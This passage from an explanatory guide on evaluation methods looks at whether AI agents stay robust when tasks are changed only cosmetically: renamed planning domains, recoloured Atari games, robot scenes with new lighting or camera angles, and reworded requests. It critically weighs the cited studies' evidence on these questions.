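Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning often showed that it had recognised a disguised domain from its structure alone. It did this for Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport, but never for the other four domains. Random names therefore don't necessarily make a task unfamiliar. Recognition doesn't seem to explain the model's resilience, though, because the net loss was seven solved tasks in each group, from 104 to 97 in the four domains it recognised and from 141 to 134 in the four it didn't.

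These counts understate how much harder the disguise made the tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro used many more reasoning tokens on the disguised tasks and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536. With a tighter limit, it would probably have failed more of them.

### Renaming a quarter of the words at a time

Comparing a fully disguised task with the original doesn't show how performance changes as more of the task is disguised. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) replaced none, a quarter, half, three quarters or all of the action and predicate names in 40 Blocksworld tasks with meaningless tokens. Breadth-first search, which tries every shorter plan before any longer one, had already found the shortest plan for each task. Renaming didn't change the rules, states, goals or length of the shortest plans.

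The model was Qwen 2.5-72B, whose weights are public. It received the full PDDL definitions but no worked examples, and could write up to 2,048 tokens. A program carried out each plan and accepted it only if every action was legal and the final state met the goal.

| Names replaced | Valid plans | Success rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 27 of 40 | 67.5% | 52.0% to 79.9% |
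| 25% | 25 of 40 | 62.5% | 47.0% to 75.8% |
| 50% | 19 of 40 | 47.5% | 32.9% to 62.5% |
| 75% | 15 of 40 | 37.5% | 24.2% to 53.0% |
| 100% | 16 of 40 | 40.0% | 26.3% to 55.4% |

The model never refused to answer. Debnath and colleagues attribute the whole decline to malformed actions, which don't follow the required format, and inapplicable ones, which break a rule such as not picking up a block that has another on top. The checker also rejects any action whose name isn't in the renamed domain. A model that writes the old name `stack` may have found the right plan and failed only to use the new name, whereas one that breaks a rule has probably failed to track the blocks' positions, so a tester should count these errors separately.

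The overall decline is more convincing than any single step in it. The rise from 37.5% to 40.0% is a difference of one task. The full drop is a net loss of 11 tasks, but the model could have lost 11 and gained none, or lost 24 and gained 13, and the second pattern would be much weaker evidence. Since the same 40 tasks appear at every level, a tester can find out which happened by comparing results task by task.

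The choice of tasks also matters. On separately generated sets of 40 tasks, the same model solved 30% of the ordinary Blocksworld tasks and 35% of the disguised ones, while the smaller Qwen2.5-14B solved 40% of the ordinary tasks and none of the disguised ones. Debnath and colleagues have no explanation for this pattern. It is a reason not to expect a drop of the same size elsewhere, though it doesn't overturn the main result, which compares each task with its own renamed versions.

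Since the structure stayed fixed, the renaming must have made the tasks harder for this model. The model may have learned Blocksworld solutions in training that the familiar names helped it recall, or meaningless names may be harder to keep track of. Renaming a newly invented domain would help separate these explanations, because the model would have no old solutions to recall. The drop that *ALIAS* found on tasks a model had never seen suggests that difficulty keeping track of the names is at least part of the explanation.

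Another check is to give the model a glossary that translates the new names back into the old ones. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* predicts that this should shrink the gap substantially if the model can combine steps of reasoning. An ideal solver would not need the glossary, since the definitions already contain every rule.

### Letters in an unfamiliar order

A dispute about analogies shows how hard it can be to agree on what a relabelled task measures. In a letter-string analogy, the solver sees one string change and must change another in the same way. If abcd becomes abce, then ijkl should become ijkm, because the last letter moves one place along the alphabet. Now suppose the question gives a new alphabet in which k and m have swapped places, so that it runs h, i, j, m, l, k, n. The string ijml should then become ijmk. This is the same analogy with the letters translated one-to-one.

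In *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Lewis and Mitchell (2024) gave such problems to people and to three GPT models. People still did well, but the models' performance fell sharply. Lewis and Mitchell took this as evidence that the models' ability to form analogies was less general than their scores on the ordinary alphabet suggested.

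In their reply, *Evidence from Counterfactual Tasks Supports Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu argued that the new alphabet had added a counting task. To find the next letter, a model has to work out positions in an unfamiliar list, and language models of that period were poor at counting for reasons that had little to do with analogy. When GPT-4 could handle the positions reliably by writing and running code, it solved the problems about as well as people did.

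Lewis and Mitchell checked that the models could generally name the next letter in a new alphabet, which is evidence against the simplest form of this objection. But a full problem can require several lookups, and the chance of an error grows with each one. A model that gets each lookup right 95% of the time will get six in a row right only about 74% of the time.

The human results show only that the problems are manageable for people, who can look back at the printed alphabet and are good at finding their place in a list. A fair control needs to share the model's limitations, so the tester could ask the same model to do the same number of lookups without any analogy. If it fails just as often, the variant mostly measures the ability to do lookups. The model should be able to use code with both alphabets, because otherwise one version of the task allows an action that the other doesn't.

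Both sides could accept that the structure is the same and that the task became harder for GPT-4. They disagree about whether working with an unfamiliar order is part of abstract reasoning or a separate demand that interferes with it. The distinction matters a great deal for a claim that the agent can't reason abstractly, but it may not matter to a tester who wants to know whether the agent will cope with unfamiliar codes at work.

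### When a name is evidence

Sensitivity to names isn't always a weakness, as the `force_confirm` example suggested. Programmers choose names to indicate what their tools do, so an agent that expects a tool called `delete` to delete something is using reliable evidence.

Suppose a tool's description is only "Removes a record". The tool might erase the record for good or move it to an archive, and the agent initially considers the two equally likely. Suppose also that 60% of erasing tools are called `delete`, compared with 5% of archiving tools. If the tool is called `delete`, the agent should raise the probability of erasure to 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.05), or about 92%. If the tester renames it `tool_7`, the probability stays at 50%. The renaming isn't cosmetic, because it removes evidence the agent needs about what the tool does. An agent that asks the user for permission in only one of the two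 cases is responding correctly to that difference.

A fuller description reduces the problem but does not always remove it. Suppose the description now says that the record goes to an archive and that anyone can restore it. Suppose also that an archiving tool is 99 times as likely as an erasing tool to have such a description. With the neutral name, the chance of erasure falls to 1%. With the name `delete`, it is still about 11%, because the agent has to allow for a mistake in the description. A cautious agent could reasonably check first at 11% and go ahead at 1%.

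This defence does not apply to PDDL, because the definitions are the rules of the task. An action called `feast` does exactly what its definition specifies. A model that plans worse because of the name has a real limitation, even if relying on names is useful elsewhere.

With ordinary tools, a tester can distinguish good inference from a shortcut by giving the agent stronger evidence. For example, the tester can have the agent call `delete` on a test record and then find that record in the archive. If the agent was treating the name as evidence, it should now behave much as it would with a neutral name, but if it still acts as though the record is gone, it is relying on the word.

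### Choosing the labels

Replacing meaningful names with meaningless labels is fair if an ideal solver could recover from the rest of the task everything the names conveyed. If it couldn't, the tester should either add the missing information to the descriptions in both versions or use new names that are just as informative.

| New labels | When to use them | What a drop may indicate |
|---|---|---|
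| Accurate synonyms | To find out whether the agent depends on particular words | A learned response to the old names |
| Meaningless strings | To find out whether the agent can work from the rules alone, when the rules are complete | Reliance on meaning, or trouble keeping track of the strings |
| Misleading words | As a separate test of how the agent handles conflicting evidence | Too much trust in names, or reasonable caution |

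For most agents that will use ordinary business software, accurate synonyms are the better default, because their future tools will have sensible names too. Meaningless strings are suitable for testing claims about general planning ability, but those tests need a control agent.

In the wug version of the order task, the descriptions of `k3`, `p8` and `m5` contain the whole chain of calls, so the agent can still find the solution. But the original words "order" and "confirm" also suggested that a customer was waiting and that the last step might be hard to undo. If either fact could affect the agent's choices, the tester has to state it in both versions. The new strings should also be short and easy to tell apart, because an agent could confuse `x7q9vk` with `x7q9kv`, a difficulty that wasn't in the original task.

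## Changing textures, colours, lighting and camera position

Similar colours can confuse an agent that works from images, much as similar labels can confuse one that works from text. An image-based agent receives only pixels, and new wallpaper or a brighter lamp can change nearly all of them without moving any objects.

Researchers began testing game-playing agents this way to find out whether the agents had overfitted, meaning that they had come to depend on accidental details of the one version they had seen. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, cite two studies from 2018, in which Zhang and colleagues abruptly changed the backgrounds of Atari games and Farebrother and colleagues showed that trained agents could not cope with more complex versions of the same games. One response was to train agents on many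 generated levels with varied scenery. Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2024), in *HackAtari*, point out that this may not be enough, since the agent that headed for the end of the level instead of the coin was playing one of these varied games.

### Recolouring an order page

Suppose the order-filling agent now works from screenshots. The page shows the order number, three buttons labelled `lookup`, `reserve` and `confirm`, and a dot that turns green when the environment accepts a call and red when it rejects one. A tester who wants to change only the page's appearance can work in four steps.

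1. List the visual features that carry task information. Here these are the text, the button labels and the colour of the dot. Colour can even be part of the goal. Ye, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *StarVLA-α*, gave a robot instructions such as "pick up the red egg", so repainting the eggs would have changed the task.
2. Recolour or re-render only the rest. The page background can go from white to pale yellow, and the buttons from grey to light blue.
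3. Keep the physics and the success checker. Each button should keep its position, its clickable area and the code behind it. In a simulated room, the tester can replay recorded actions from the same starting state. They should lead to the same end state, because new paint doesn't affect how objects move.
4. Confirm that every relevant object is still visible and distinguishable. Many simulators can report which object each pixel belongs to, so a script can count each object's pixels and compare its colour with its surroundings.

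If the new theme turns both dots blue, the variant has a structural leak, because an agent that clicks the wrong button can no longer tell from the dot that it did. The shortest solution still earns 0.81 because every call in it succeeds.

The last check has to use the image that the agent receives. Many game-playing agents receive a small greyscale image. A common conversion formula adds 0.299 times red, 0.587 times green and 0.114 times blue, so a pure red of brightness 255 and a pure green of brightness 130 both become 76. A person could easily tell the two dots apart, but the agent would receive identical grey dots.

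### Editing Atari games in memory

HackAtari is a set of modified Atari games based on the Arcade Learning Environment, the most widely used collection of games for training agents by reward. The games' source code isn't public, so HackAtari changes values in a game's memory while the game runs. In Freeway, where the player guides a chicken across a busy road, Delfosse and colleagues found that memory cells 77 to 86 hold the colours of the cars. Writing 0 into all of them turns every car black. Other cells control how the cars move, so a tester can change the colours without changing the traffic.

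An edit can also fail silently. In Pong, two memory cells hold the position of the opponent's paddle. Overwriting cell 21 works, but overwriting cell 50 has no effect because the game replaces the value at the next step. *JAXtari* (2026) describes rebuilding the games so that testers can edit the rules and objects directly. Testers then don't have to guess which memory cell to overwrite, but they depend on the new game matching the old one.

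By 2025 HackAtari had more than 224 variations. Blüml and colleagues tested 32 of them, across 17 games, on agents trained only on the original games. Six types of agent learned from pixels using standard algorithms (DQN, its descendants i-DQN and MDQN, C51, PPO and IMPALA), and each trained on 200 million frames. The researchers also tested agents that receive the positions or outlines of objects instead of the raw picture.

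To compare games with different scoring systems, they measured change relative to random play:

change = ((V − Rᵥ) − (O − R)) / |O − R|

O and V are the agent's scores on the original and the variant, and R and Rᵥ are the scores of an agent that presses buttons at random. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy bricks, PPO scored 391 on the original and 4 after the paddle and ball turned red. The random agent scored 1.31 and 1.00. Subtracting these scores leaves 389.69 and 3, so the change was (3 − 389.69) / 389.69, or −99%.

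The table shows typical scores before and after each change.

| Game and change | Kind | DQN | PPO | IMPALA | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing, player turns red | Cosmetic | 92 → −2 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 | −2.8 → −0.9 |
| Breakout, paddle and ball turn red | Cosmetic | 123 → 4 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 | 8.4 → 10.3 |
| River Raid, new colours | Cosmetic | 14,030 → 439 | 16,186 → 368 | 17,421 → 721 | Not tested |
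| Space Invaders, shields move one pixel | Near-cosmetic | 4,173 → 1,314 | 1,406 → 1,533 | 11,514 → 10,415 | Not tested |
| Space Invaders, shields move three pixels | Near-cosmetic | 4,173 → 475 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 | 238 → 287 |
| Freeway, all cars stop | Structural | 27 → 0 | 31 → 7.6 | 33 → 35 | 17.7 → 35.8 |
| Pong, opponent stands still after its shot | Structural | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 | −15.2 → −12.2 |

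IMPALA was the most robust of the pixel-based agents, but it still lost more than half its score on 10 of the 15 variants that the researchers also gave to people.

### Whether the variants were harder for people

An agent's collapse means little if the new version is harder for everyone, so Blüml and colleagues recruited people online and gave each of them one game and one variation of it. The players practised the original for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 while the researchers recorded their scores, and then played the variation for 15. Of the 160 people who finished, the researchers excluded those who had clearly stopped playing or had reported technical trouble, which left 128, or eight or nine per game.

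Scores rose on 13 of the 15 variations. They fell slightly in Bank Heist, where the variation added police cars that constantly chase the player, and more clearly in Ms. Pac-Man, where it replaced the maze. The researchers suggest that fatigue or habits suited to the old maze may explain the drop in Ms. Pac-Man.

For most of the games, this is good evidence that the variation was no harder for people. But only two of the 15 were recolourings, and the Boxing result is weak evidence because people scored no better than random play on either version. The human evidence on recolouring therefore comes almost entirely from Breakout. The 95% confidence interval for people's scores after the change runs from 4 to 19. A loss as severe as PPO's would have left them at about 1, so the study rules out a loss that large.

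Everyone played the original first, so practice may have hidden a small increase in difficulty. The sample instructions for Freeway also told players, but not agents, that the cars would be stationary. A stricter study would give half the players the variation first and leave the change unexplained.

People also saw the games in colour, while PPO received greyscale images. If the red ball was hard to see in grey, only PPO had that problem. The best control is to train a new agent on the variation, as Delfosse and colleagues did in Freeway. PPO's score fell from 31.4 to 24.6 when all the cars turned black, but a PPO agent trained with black cars scored 32.7. The black cars were therefore visible enough to avoid, and the first agent's score fell because of what it had learned.

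### What each kind of variation can show

Recolouring can show that an agent depends on particular colours or shades, provided the objects remain visible and the rules don't change. There is good evidence that the rules stayed the same in these games. One version of PPO receives only a black-and-white map of where the objects are. When the colours changed, its score went from 259 to 256 in Breakout and stayed at 96 in Boxing.

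The size of the recoloured area matters less than what it contains. Turning every brick in Breakout red changes far more of the screen than recolouring the ball and paddle, yet PPO's score went from 391 to 413. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes a fairer comparison by recolouring either the bricks or the score display and upper wall, which cover a similar number of pixels. If one change hurts performance much more than the other, the amount of altered screen can't be the reason.

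Moving the shields in Space Invaders is only near-cosmetic, because a shield that moves by one pixel blocks slightly different shots. Standard preprocessing shrinks the 160-pixel-wide picture to 84 pixels, so a one-pixel shift moves the shields by about half a pixel in the agent's image. DQN still lost most of its score after this shift, but i-DQN's score rose from 3,225 to 3,853. After a three-pixel shift, DQN, i-DQN and MDQN all lost at least two-thirds of their scores. The human scores make it unlikely that the game had become much harder, so these agents probably relied on exact positions. But a small drop, like PPO's, could be due to the shields blocking different shots.

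Structural variations test something other than cosmetic invariance. In ordinary Pong, the opponent's paddle follows the ball, so an agent can infer the ball's height from the paddle's. When the opponent stands still, an agent that relies on the paddle loses that cue. Delfosse and colleagues found that PPO's score fell from 16.0 to −12.6 under this change, while an agent trained against the still opponent scored 18.1. The variation is therefore winnable, and the first agent had learned a shortcut. This finding is valuable, but the drop in score isn't a failure of cosmetic invariance, because the opponent's behaviour is part of the task.

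Results from stopped cars are harder to generalise. PPO scored 7.6 in the version that people played, but 39 in a version that stops the cars at the edge. IMPALA scored 35 in the first and 11 in the second. A tester can conclude that these agents had not learned a general way to cross a road, but cannot predict how they would handle a third arrangement of cars.

A variation's name can mislead about whether the change is only cosmetic. HackAtari includes an edit to the game Asterix that sounds cosmetic, replacing the player's character with Obelix, but it raised the random agent's score from 219 to 2,063. A random agent ignores the screen, so new artwork can't help it, and the edit must have changed the scoring or some other rule. In River Raid, the random agent scored 1,534 before the recolouring and 1,476 after it, a difference well within chance. Comparing a random agent's scores before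 and after an edit is a simple way to check, in any game, whether a supposedly cosmetic change has altered the rules. The random agent's score is also a baseline for other agents, and all the pixel-based agents tested in the recoloured River Raid scored below it.

### Robot arms in new surroundings

Robot camera images include shadows, reflections and perspective, unlike the flat-coloured images of an Atari game. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and produce movements for a robot arm. The tasks came from LIBERO, a simulated benchmark with jobs such as pushing a plate to the front of a stove.

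The researchers changed the background by drawing on 950 textures for the room and by changing the surface of the table or floor. They changed the colour and direction of the lighting, the strength of reflections, and whether objects cast shadows. They also moved the camera that views the whole scene up to twice as far away, swung it around the scene by 15 to 75 degrees, or tilted it by 2 to 10 degrees. The table gives the percentage of tasks that each model completed.

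| Model | Original | New background | New lighting | Moved camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 25.3 | 4.4 | 1.1 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 92.4 | 85.8 | 59.7 |
| OpenVLA-OFT_w, no wrist camera | 95.3 | 92.5 | 68.2 | 16.8 |
| OpenVLA-OFT_m, trained on all task sets together | 97.6 | 83.6 | 91.6 | 57.9 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 78.5 | 79.6 | 15.8 |
| π0-fast | 85.5 | 67.7 | 73.0 | 66.4 |
| Nora | 87.9 | 50.5 | 31.0 | 4.0 |
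| WorldVLA | 79.1 | 14.5 | 29.4 | 0.3 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 80.0 | 59.1 | 4.3 |
| RIPT-VLA | 97.5 | 90.4 | 87.9 | 58.3 |

On average, the models lost 23 percentage points with a new background, 30 with new lighting and 62 with a moved camera. The losses varied widely between models. With a new background, for example, OpenVLA-OFT lost fewer than 5 points and WorldVLA lost almost 65.

Several models were surprisingly stable under new lighting. To find out why, Fei and colleagues replaced camera images with black frames. Success fell to nearly zero when they blacked out every camera, so the models did rely on camera images. When they blacked out only the scene camera, three models that also had a camera on the robot's wrist still completed 43.6%, 43.0% and 67.3% of tasks. They concluded that the close-up wrist view had kept these models stable because new lighting affects it less.

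Results from the two versions of OpenVLA-OFT support this explanation. New lighting lowered the score of the version with a wrist camera by 11.3 points and that of the version without one by 27.1. But the wrist view can't be the whole explanation, because OpenVLA-OFT did better under new lighting (85.8%) than any of the three models did with the scene camera blacked out. Either it was still getting useful information from the scene camera, or the black frames themselves were disruptive.

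Testers should vary every camera the agent uses, or report which ones stayed the same. Otherwise an agent can appear to tolerate a change that it mostly did not see.

An agent can also pass a background test without looking closely at the objects. When Fei and colleagues moved the target objects, success fell sharply, which suggests that the models had partly memorised where to reach. A memorised movement still works when only the background changes. Moving the object is therefore a useful sensitivity control, meaning a change that should alter the robot's movements.

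More varied training can close much of the gap. Ye and colleagues trained a newer model on both plain and randomised scenes from RoboTwin 2.0, a benchmark for two-armed robots. It completed 88.2% of tasks in plain scenes and 88.3% in randomised ones. The randomised scenes also varied clutter and table height, so the comparison isn't purely cosmetic. The differences were larger on some individual tasks. Success at placing bread in a basket fell from 91% in plain scenes to 78% in randomised ones, while success at moving a stapler onto a pad rose from 74% to 90%.

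### How visual changes leak into the task

Changing colours may make an object almost invisible against its background, such as a white plate on a newly white table. Testers sometimes cause this by accident because one setting controls several things. According to HackAtari's notes, changing the background colour in Chopper Command also changes the colours of the enemies. Testers can catch the problem by checking contrast in the final image, since the list of intended edits won't reveal it.

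In a single image, the gap between a gripper and its shadow shows how far the gripper is above the table, so removing the shadow removes a depth cue. LIBERO-Plus combines shadows with the colour, direction and reflection of light in a single score, so the 27.1 points that OpenVLA-OFT_w lost may be partly due to missing information. Testers should score shadow removal separately. They should also be careful with coloured light, because under a strong red lamp a robot may be unable to tell which bowl is red.

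After the camera moves, the robot's arm may block the view of the object it has to grasp, or the new view may reveal something that was hidden behind a box. The tester should compare how much of each relevant object is visible throughout a run, since an object may be in clear view at the start and disappear as the arm approaches.

**Backgrounds that correlate with progress.** Suppose the order page's background darkens slightly after each successful call. The agent could count the shades instead of reading the page, so a variant that adds or removes such a background also adds or removes a cue. In the game StarGunner, the mountains scroll as the player moves, which gives the agent information about movement. HackAtari includes one version with still mountains and another without mountains. The agent i-DQN scored 55,411 on the original, 53,965 with still mountains and 9,726 with none. It seems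 to have relied on the mountains being present, but hardly on their movement. As with the painted drawers, a new backdrop must not depend on the hidden state, so the tester can choose it at random before the run starts and leave it unchanged.

### Whether moving the camera is cosmetic

A camera move is arguably cosmetic because the objects, the robot's movements and the success checker all stay the same, and a replay of the original actions would still succeed. If the agent received a complete list of object positions instead of an image, its input wouldn't change.

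But an agent that works from images doesn't receive that list, and an isomorphism has to match observations too. A view that hides or reveals an object breaks the match. Doubling the camera's distance can also break it, because an object then covers about a quarter as many pixels, and the handle that shows which way a cup is facing may no longer be visible.

Moving the camera also changes how positions in the image correspond to physical positions. In the original view, an object that appears to the right of the gripper might be to the robot's right. After the camera moves 75 degrees around the table, the same offset in the image mostly reflects how far forward the object is. An ideal solver could work out the new viewpoint from the table and the robot's base, if both are visible, but a robot policy trained on only one viewpoint never needed to do this during training.

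Some evidence suggests that most of the moved views still contain enough information. Fei and colleagues trained OpenVLA-OFT_m further on more than 20,000 successful runs in varied scenes, using camera angles that differed by 5 degrees from those in the test. On the final benchmark, its success rate with a moved camera rose from 55.6% to 92.8%. This doesn't show whether the scene camera's views are enough on their own, because the model also had a wrist camera. Training the version without a wrist camera in the same way would test this better.

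A small camera move can count as cosmetic if the same relevant objects stay visible at a usable size and the image shows enough of the robot to reveal the viewpoint. A drop in performance would then reflect either a shift in difficulty or the agent's dependence on a familiar view. Larger moves change the information the agent receives, so the tester should treat them as structural unless checking the images shows otherwise. The tester should keep results for camera moves of any size separate from those for wallpaper and paint, because an average of the three would mostly reflect how far the camera moved.

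## Rewording the task

Rewording a written request can change the task, because the same words carry both its style and its content. Repainting a wall, by contrast, leaves the objects in front of it unchanged. A language model can reword a request in seconds, so most of the effort goes into checking that the task is still the same.

Most research on agent robustness has changed prompt templates, tool interfaces or environment settings rather than the wording of requests, according to *Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability* (2026), a study of 29 types of paraphrase.

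### From a request to a checked rewording

1. Mark the content that must survive: entities, numbers, constraints, negations and permissions. In "Cancel Bob's booking for 5 January, but don't refund it without asking me", the tester would mark Bob, the booking, the date, the ban on refunds and the exception to it.
2. Choose one operation from the table below. If a variant combines several and the agent fails, the tester can't tell which one mattered.
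3. Generate several candidates. A script can handle formatting and simple reordering, while paraphrases usually need a language model, which should receive the marked content along with the request.
4. Filter them. A script can confirm that every marked name and number is still there. One or more other models can then compare each candidate with the original and look for changes in meaning.
5. Ask people to read a sample of both accepted and rejected candidates. The accepted ones show what the filter missed, and the rejected ones show whether it is too strict.

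The examples start from "Order 4417 is waiting. Confirm it, but do not phone the customer."

| Operation | Example | Typical accident |
|---|---|---|
| Synonym | "Order 4417 is pending." | "Pending" may be an official status in the shop's system |
| Change of syntax | "Confirm order 4417, which is waiting, but do not phone the customer." | A condition attaches to the wrong part of the sentence |
| Full paraphrase | "Please get order 4417 confirmed without phoning the customer." | A constraint disappears or becomes weaker |
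| Reordering | "Do not phone the customer. Order 4417 is waiting. Confirm it." | A word such as "it" ends up pointing at something else |
| Formatting | Each sentence becomes a bullet point | The bullets look like separate jobs |
| Added irrelevant text | "The office has new chairs." | The extra sentence seems to matter |

Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026) followed a similar procedure on a large scale in *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*. They tested models that watch a robot and score from 1 to 5 how well it carried out an instruction. These models are graders rather than agents, but rewording poses the same problem. GPT-5 wrote the candidate rewordings, and three other models compared each one with the original. Any of the three could reject it.

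Two people also read 210 of the candidates, and at least one of them objected to 25. The filter had rejected 24 of those, along with 17 that neither person objected to. Of the 169 it accepted, one was faulty. At that rate, about 130 of the 21,673 rewordings in the finished benchmark would be faulty. A filter this strict probably also removes some unusual but valid phrasings that real users would write.

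Many of the rejected candidates read well. One changed "near" a can to "next to" it, which narrows the range of acceptable positions. Another replaced placing an apple with dropping it. A third changed holding bread over a plate, without putting it down, to putting it on the plate.

With the filtered set, GPT-5.1 judged the same robot run a failure under one wording and a success under another in 15.3% of cases when only synonyms changed, 20.4% when syntax changed, and 30.0% when the rewording switched between describing the goal and describing the action. Jeung and colleagues also asked seven models identical questions ten times each. The standard deviation of the scores averaged 0.09, compared with 0.52 across paraphrases, so variation between repeated answers explains little of the effect.

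They also examined how many paraphrases such a test needs. For one model, the share of contradictory judgements stopped rising at seven paraphrases per run. For another, it rose only from 26.3% at seven paraphrases to 29.0% at fifteen.

### Two paraphrases of the order request

Suppose the shop's `confirm` tool now accepts an item code as well as a reservation number. The agent could then skip the reservation, and only the request forbids this. The success checker passes a run if the agent made a reservation before confirming the order.

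| Version | Request |
|---|---|
| Original | Confirm order 4417. Reserve the item before confirming, and do not reserve more than one unit. |
| Faithful | Order 4417 needs confirming. You must set the item aside first, one unit at most. |
| Faulty | Confirm order 4417. It is best to reserve the item before confirming, and do not reserve more than one unit. |

The faithful version replaces most of the words but keeps the order number, the required sequence and the limit. It also drops the word "reserve", which matched the name of a tool. An agent that relied on that match now has to read the tool's description.

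The faulty version adds a few words that turn a rule into advice. The agent may now call `lookup` and then `confirm`, which earns the reward on the second call and gives a return of 0.9. Under the original rule the best return is 0.81, so the two tasks can't be isomorphic. If the tester keeps the old checker, an agent that reasonably ignores the advice fails, and the tester wrongly concludes that the agent is sensitive to wording.

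A filter that measures how many characters have changed would rank the faulty version higher. So might a judge that checks only whether a correct solution to the original still works, because the sequence lookup, reserve, confirm solves both versions. The filter also has to check whether the original wording allowed everything the new wording allows.

### Other ways the task can change

A rewording can widen or narrow an instruction's scope. "Do not email customers about delays" leaves the agent free to email them about refunds, but "Do not email customers" doesn't. A rewording can also give away part of the solution, for example by replacing "complete the order" with "look up the order, reserve the item and confirm". Changing the instructions about when to give up can also change what the agent does. In *The Troy Moment* (2026), one model moved from asking a human for help towards stopping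 when the prompt included an explicit instruction to stop if the tests were flawed.

Tone can alter permissions and stakes without changing any fact. An agent told to "confirm this immediately" may be justified in skipping an optional check that it would have time for if told to "confirm this when you have a moment". "Feel free to confirm it" could mean that confirming is optional. A tester who wants to study urgency should do so in a separate test.

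Length is harder to keep fixed, because a fuller explanation uses more tokens even if it adds no information. When de Zarzà and colleagues expanded science problems with clarifying text, the Qwen3 models improved slightly while the gpt-oss and DeepSeek models got worse. Padding the original with neutral text to the same length would help show whether the wording or the length caused these changes.

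Added text is cosmetic only if a careful reader would know to ignore it. De Zarzà and colleagues also added comparisons with alternative scenarios or common misconceptions, which they treated as a control that changes the meaning. These comparisons lowered the average score of all seven models. But the score measured how closely an answer's text resembled a reference solution, so an answer that also discussed the comparison could have lost marks without being wrong.

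### Wording against presentation in AgentDiff

*AgentDiff* (Zhang and Guo, 2026) compares changes to the words that carry a question's content with changes to its presentation. Zhang and Guo call the first group "meaning-bearing", although all five operations are supposed to preserve the meaning.

| Operation | Group | How they made the variant | Average edit distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | Meaning-bearing | A model rewrote the whole question | 0.480 |
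| Synonym | Meaning-bearing | A model replaced two or three common verbs or adjectives | 0.257 |
| Reordering | Presentation | A script moved sentences or clauses | 0.284 |
| Formatting | Presentation | A script put statements on separate lines or in bullets | 0.078 |
| Distractor | Presentation | A script inserted an irrelevant sentence | 0.485 |

Edit distance counts the character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into the other, scaled so that 0 means the texts are identical.

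The questions came from GSM8K (school arithmetic), MATH (competition mathematics) and HotpotQA (questions that require facts from several documents). Ten models answered them both by writing out their reasoning and by alternating reasoning with actions. Across the three datasets, that makes 60 configurations, and eight more for comparing paraphrase generators bring the total to 68. There were 1,530 runs on original questions and about 11,150 on variants.

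A second model, the equivalence judge, read each paraphrase and synonym variant and accepted it if correct solutions to the original and the variant would give the same answer. For the presentation variants, a script checked that numbers, units and question words were still present.

Zhang and Guo then measured how often the agent's final answer to a variant differed from its answer to the original, whether or not either was correct. They averaged this rate over the two meaning-bearing operations and subtracted the average for the three presentation operations. The mean gap was 18.90 percentage points.

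Larger edits might change the answer more often, whatever their type, so the researchers also matched the groups by edit distance. They sorted each configuration's variants into ten bins by edit distance and kept equal numbers from each group in every bin. The gap rose slightly to 19.69 points and was positive in 64 of the 68 configurations. Matching by shared words, length or a numerical measure of similarity in meaning gave similar results.

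Two edits with the same edit distance can disrupt a task to different degrees. Adding a distractor leaves every original word in place, while a paraphrase of the same edit distance may keep very few.

In a further 1,800 runs with another model, qwen2.5-14B, both groups of changes usually left the agent's first action unchanged, but its later reasoning differed more from the original after meaning-bearing rewrites. Some of this difference may come from the new words in the question, since agents often repeat a question's wording as they reason.

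### What could inflate the gap

The generator was qwen2.5-3B, a small model, and the equivalence judge was the somewhat larger qwen2.5-7B. If the generator changes a question's meaning and the judge misses it, an agent that reads the new question correctly will give a different answer and be marked inconsistent. Such mistakes mainly affect the meaning-bearing variants, because scripts produced the others. In the robot study, people objected to 12% of unfiltered candidates from GPT-5, a much stronger generator. Zhang and Guo did not have people label the variants for equivalence, but they list such labeling as a possible extension.

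The result also depends heavily on the Qwen models. Without them, the gap across the remaining 48 configurations is 11.10 points, so the gap across the 20 Qwen configurations must average about 40 points. Those 48 configurations all come from eight non-Qwen models, so the eight extra configurations must all be Qwen ones, which gives that family more weight in the headline figure.

Other checks in the paper are less favourable still:

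- A judge from a different family reviewed 1,486 decisions. Its agreement with the first judge was moderate (a kappa of 0.50, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), and the gap was positive in only 20 of 36 configurations.
- Zhang and Guo had predicted where the gap should appear for qwen2.5-14B, which was not among the original ten models. In those four configurations it averaged 1.08 points and was positive in three.
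- A breakdown of 28 original configurations shows a positive gap in only 14. The headline result leaves just four of 68 without one, so the two counts can't come from the same measurement.

The paper never reruns the unchanged questions, so it doesn't measure ordinary run-to-run variation, which can be large. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) repeated identical requests to six models and found an average consistency of 0.87 for which tools they called and in what order, but only 0.69 for the inputs they gave those tools. If such variation affects both groups in AgentDiff equally, most of it cancels when one rate is subtracted from the other. It probably didn't create the whole gap, but unless it is measured, nobody can tell how many of the changed answers in either group were due to the rewording.

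AgentDiff is reasonable evidence that many agents changed their answers more often after these particular rewrites, but much weaker evidence that sensitivity to wording alone accounts for 19.69 points, since faulty rewrites could have caused a substantial part of that.

### How often an alarm is false

Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) investigated faulty rewrites directly in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*. They collected 191 rules for how a model's output should respond to a change in its input, and applied 36 of them to three models in about 560,000 tests. The tasks were answering questions, judging sentiment, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and identifying relationships between people or things. On average, the models' outputs broke the expected rule in 18% of tests.

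The researchers then examined more than 900 of these violations by hand and judged 62% to be real faults. They had sampled equally from each combination of model, task and rule, so the figure doesn't give the exact share of false alarms among all violations, but it suggests that a tester who counts every changed answer as a failure will often be wrong.

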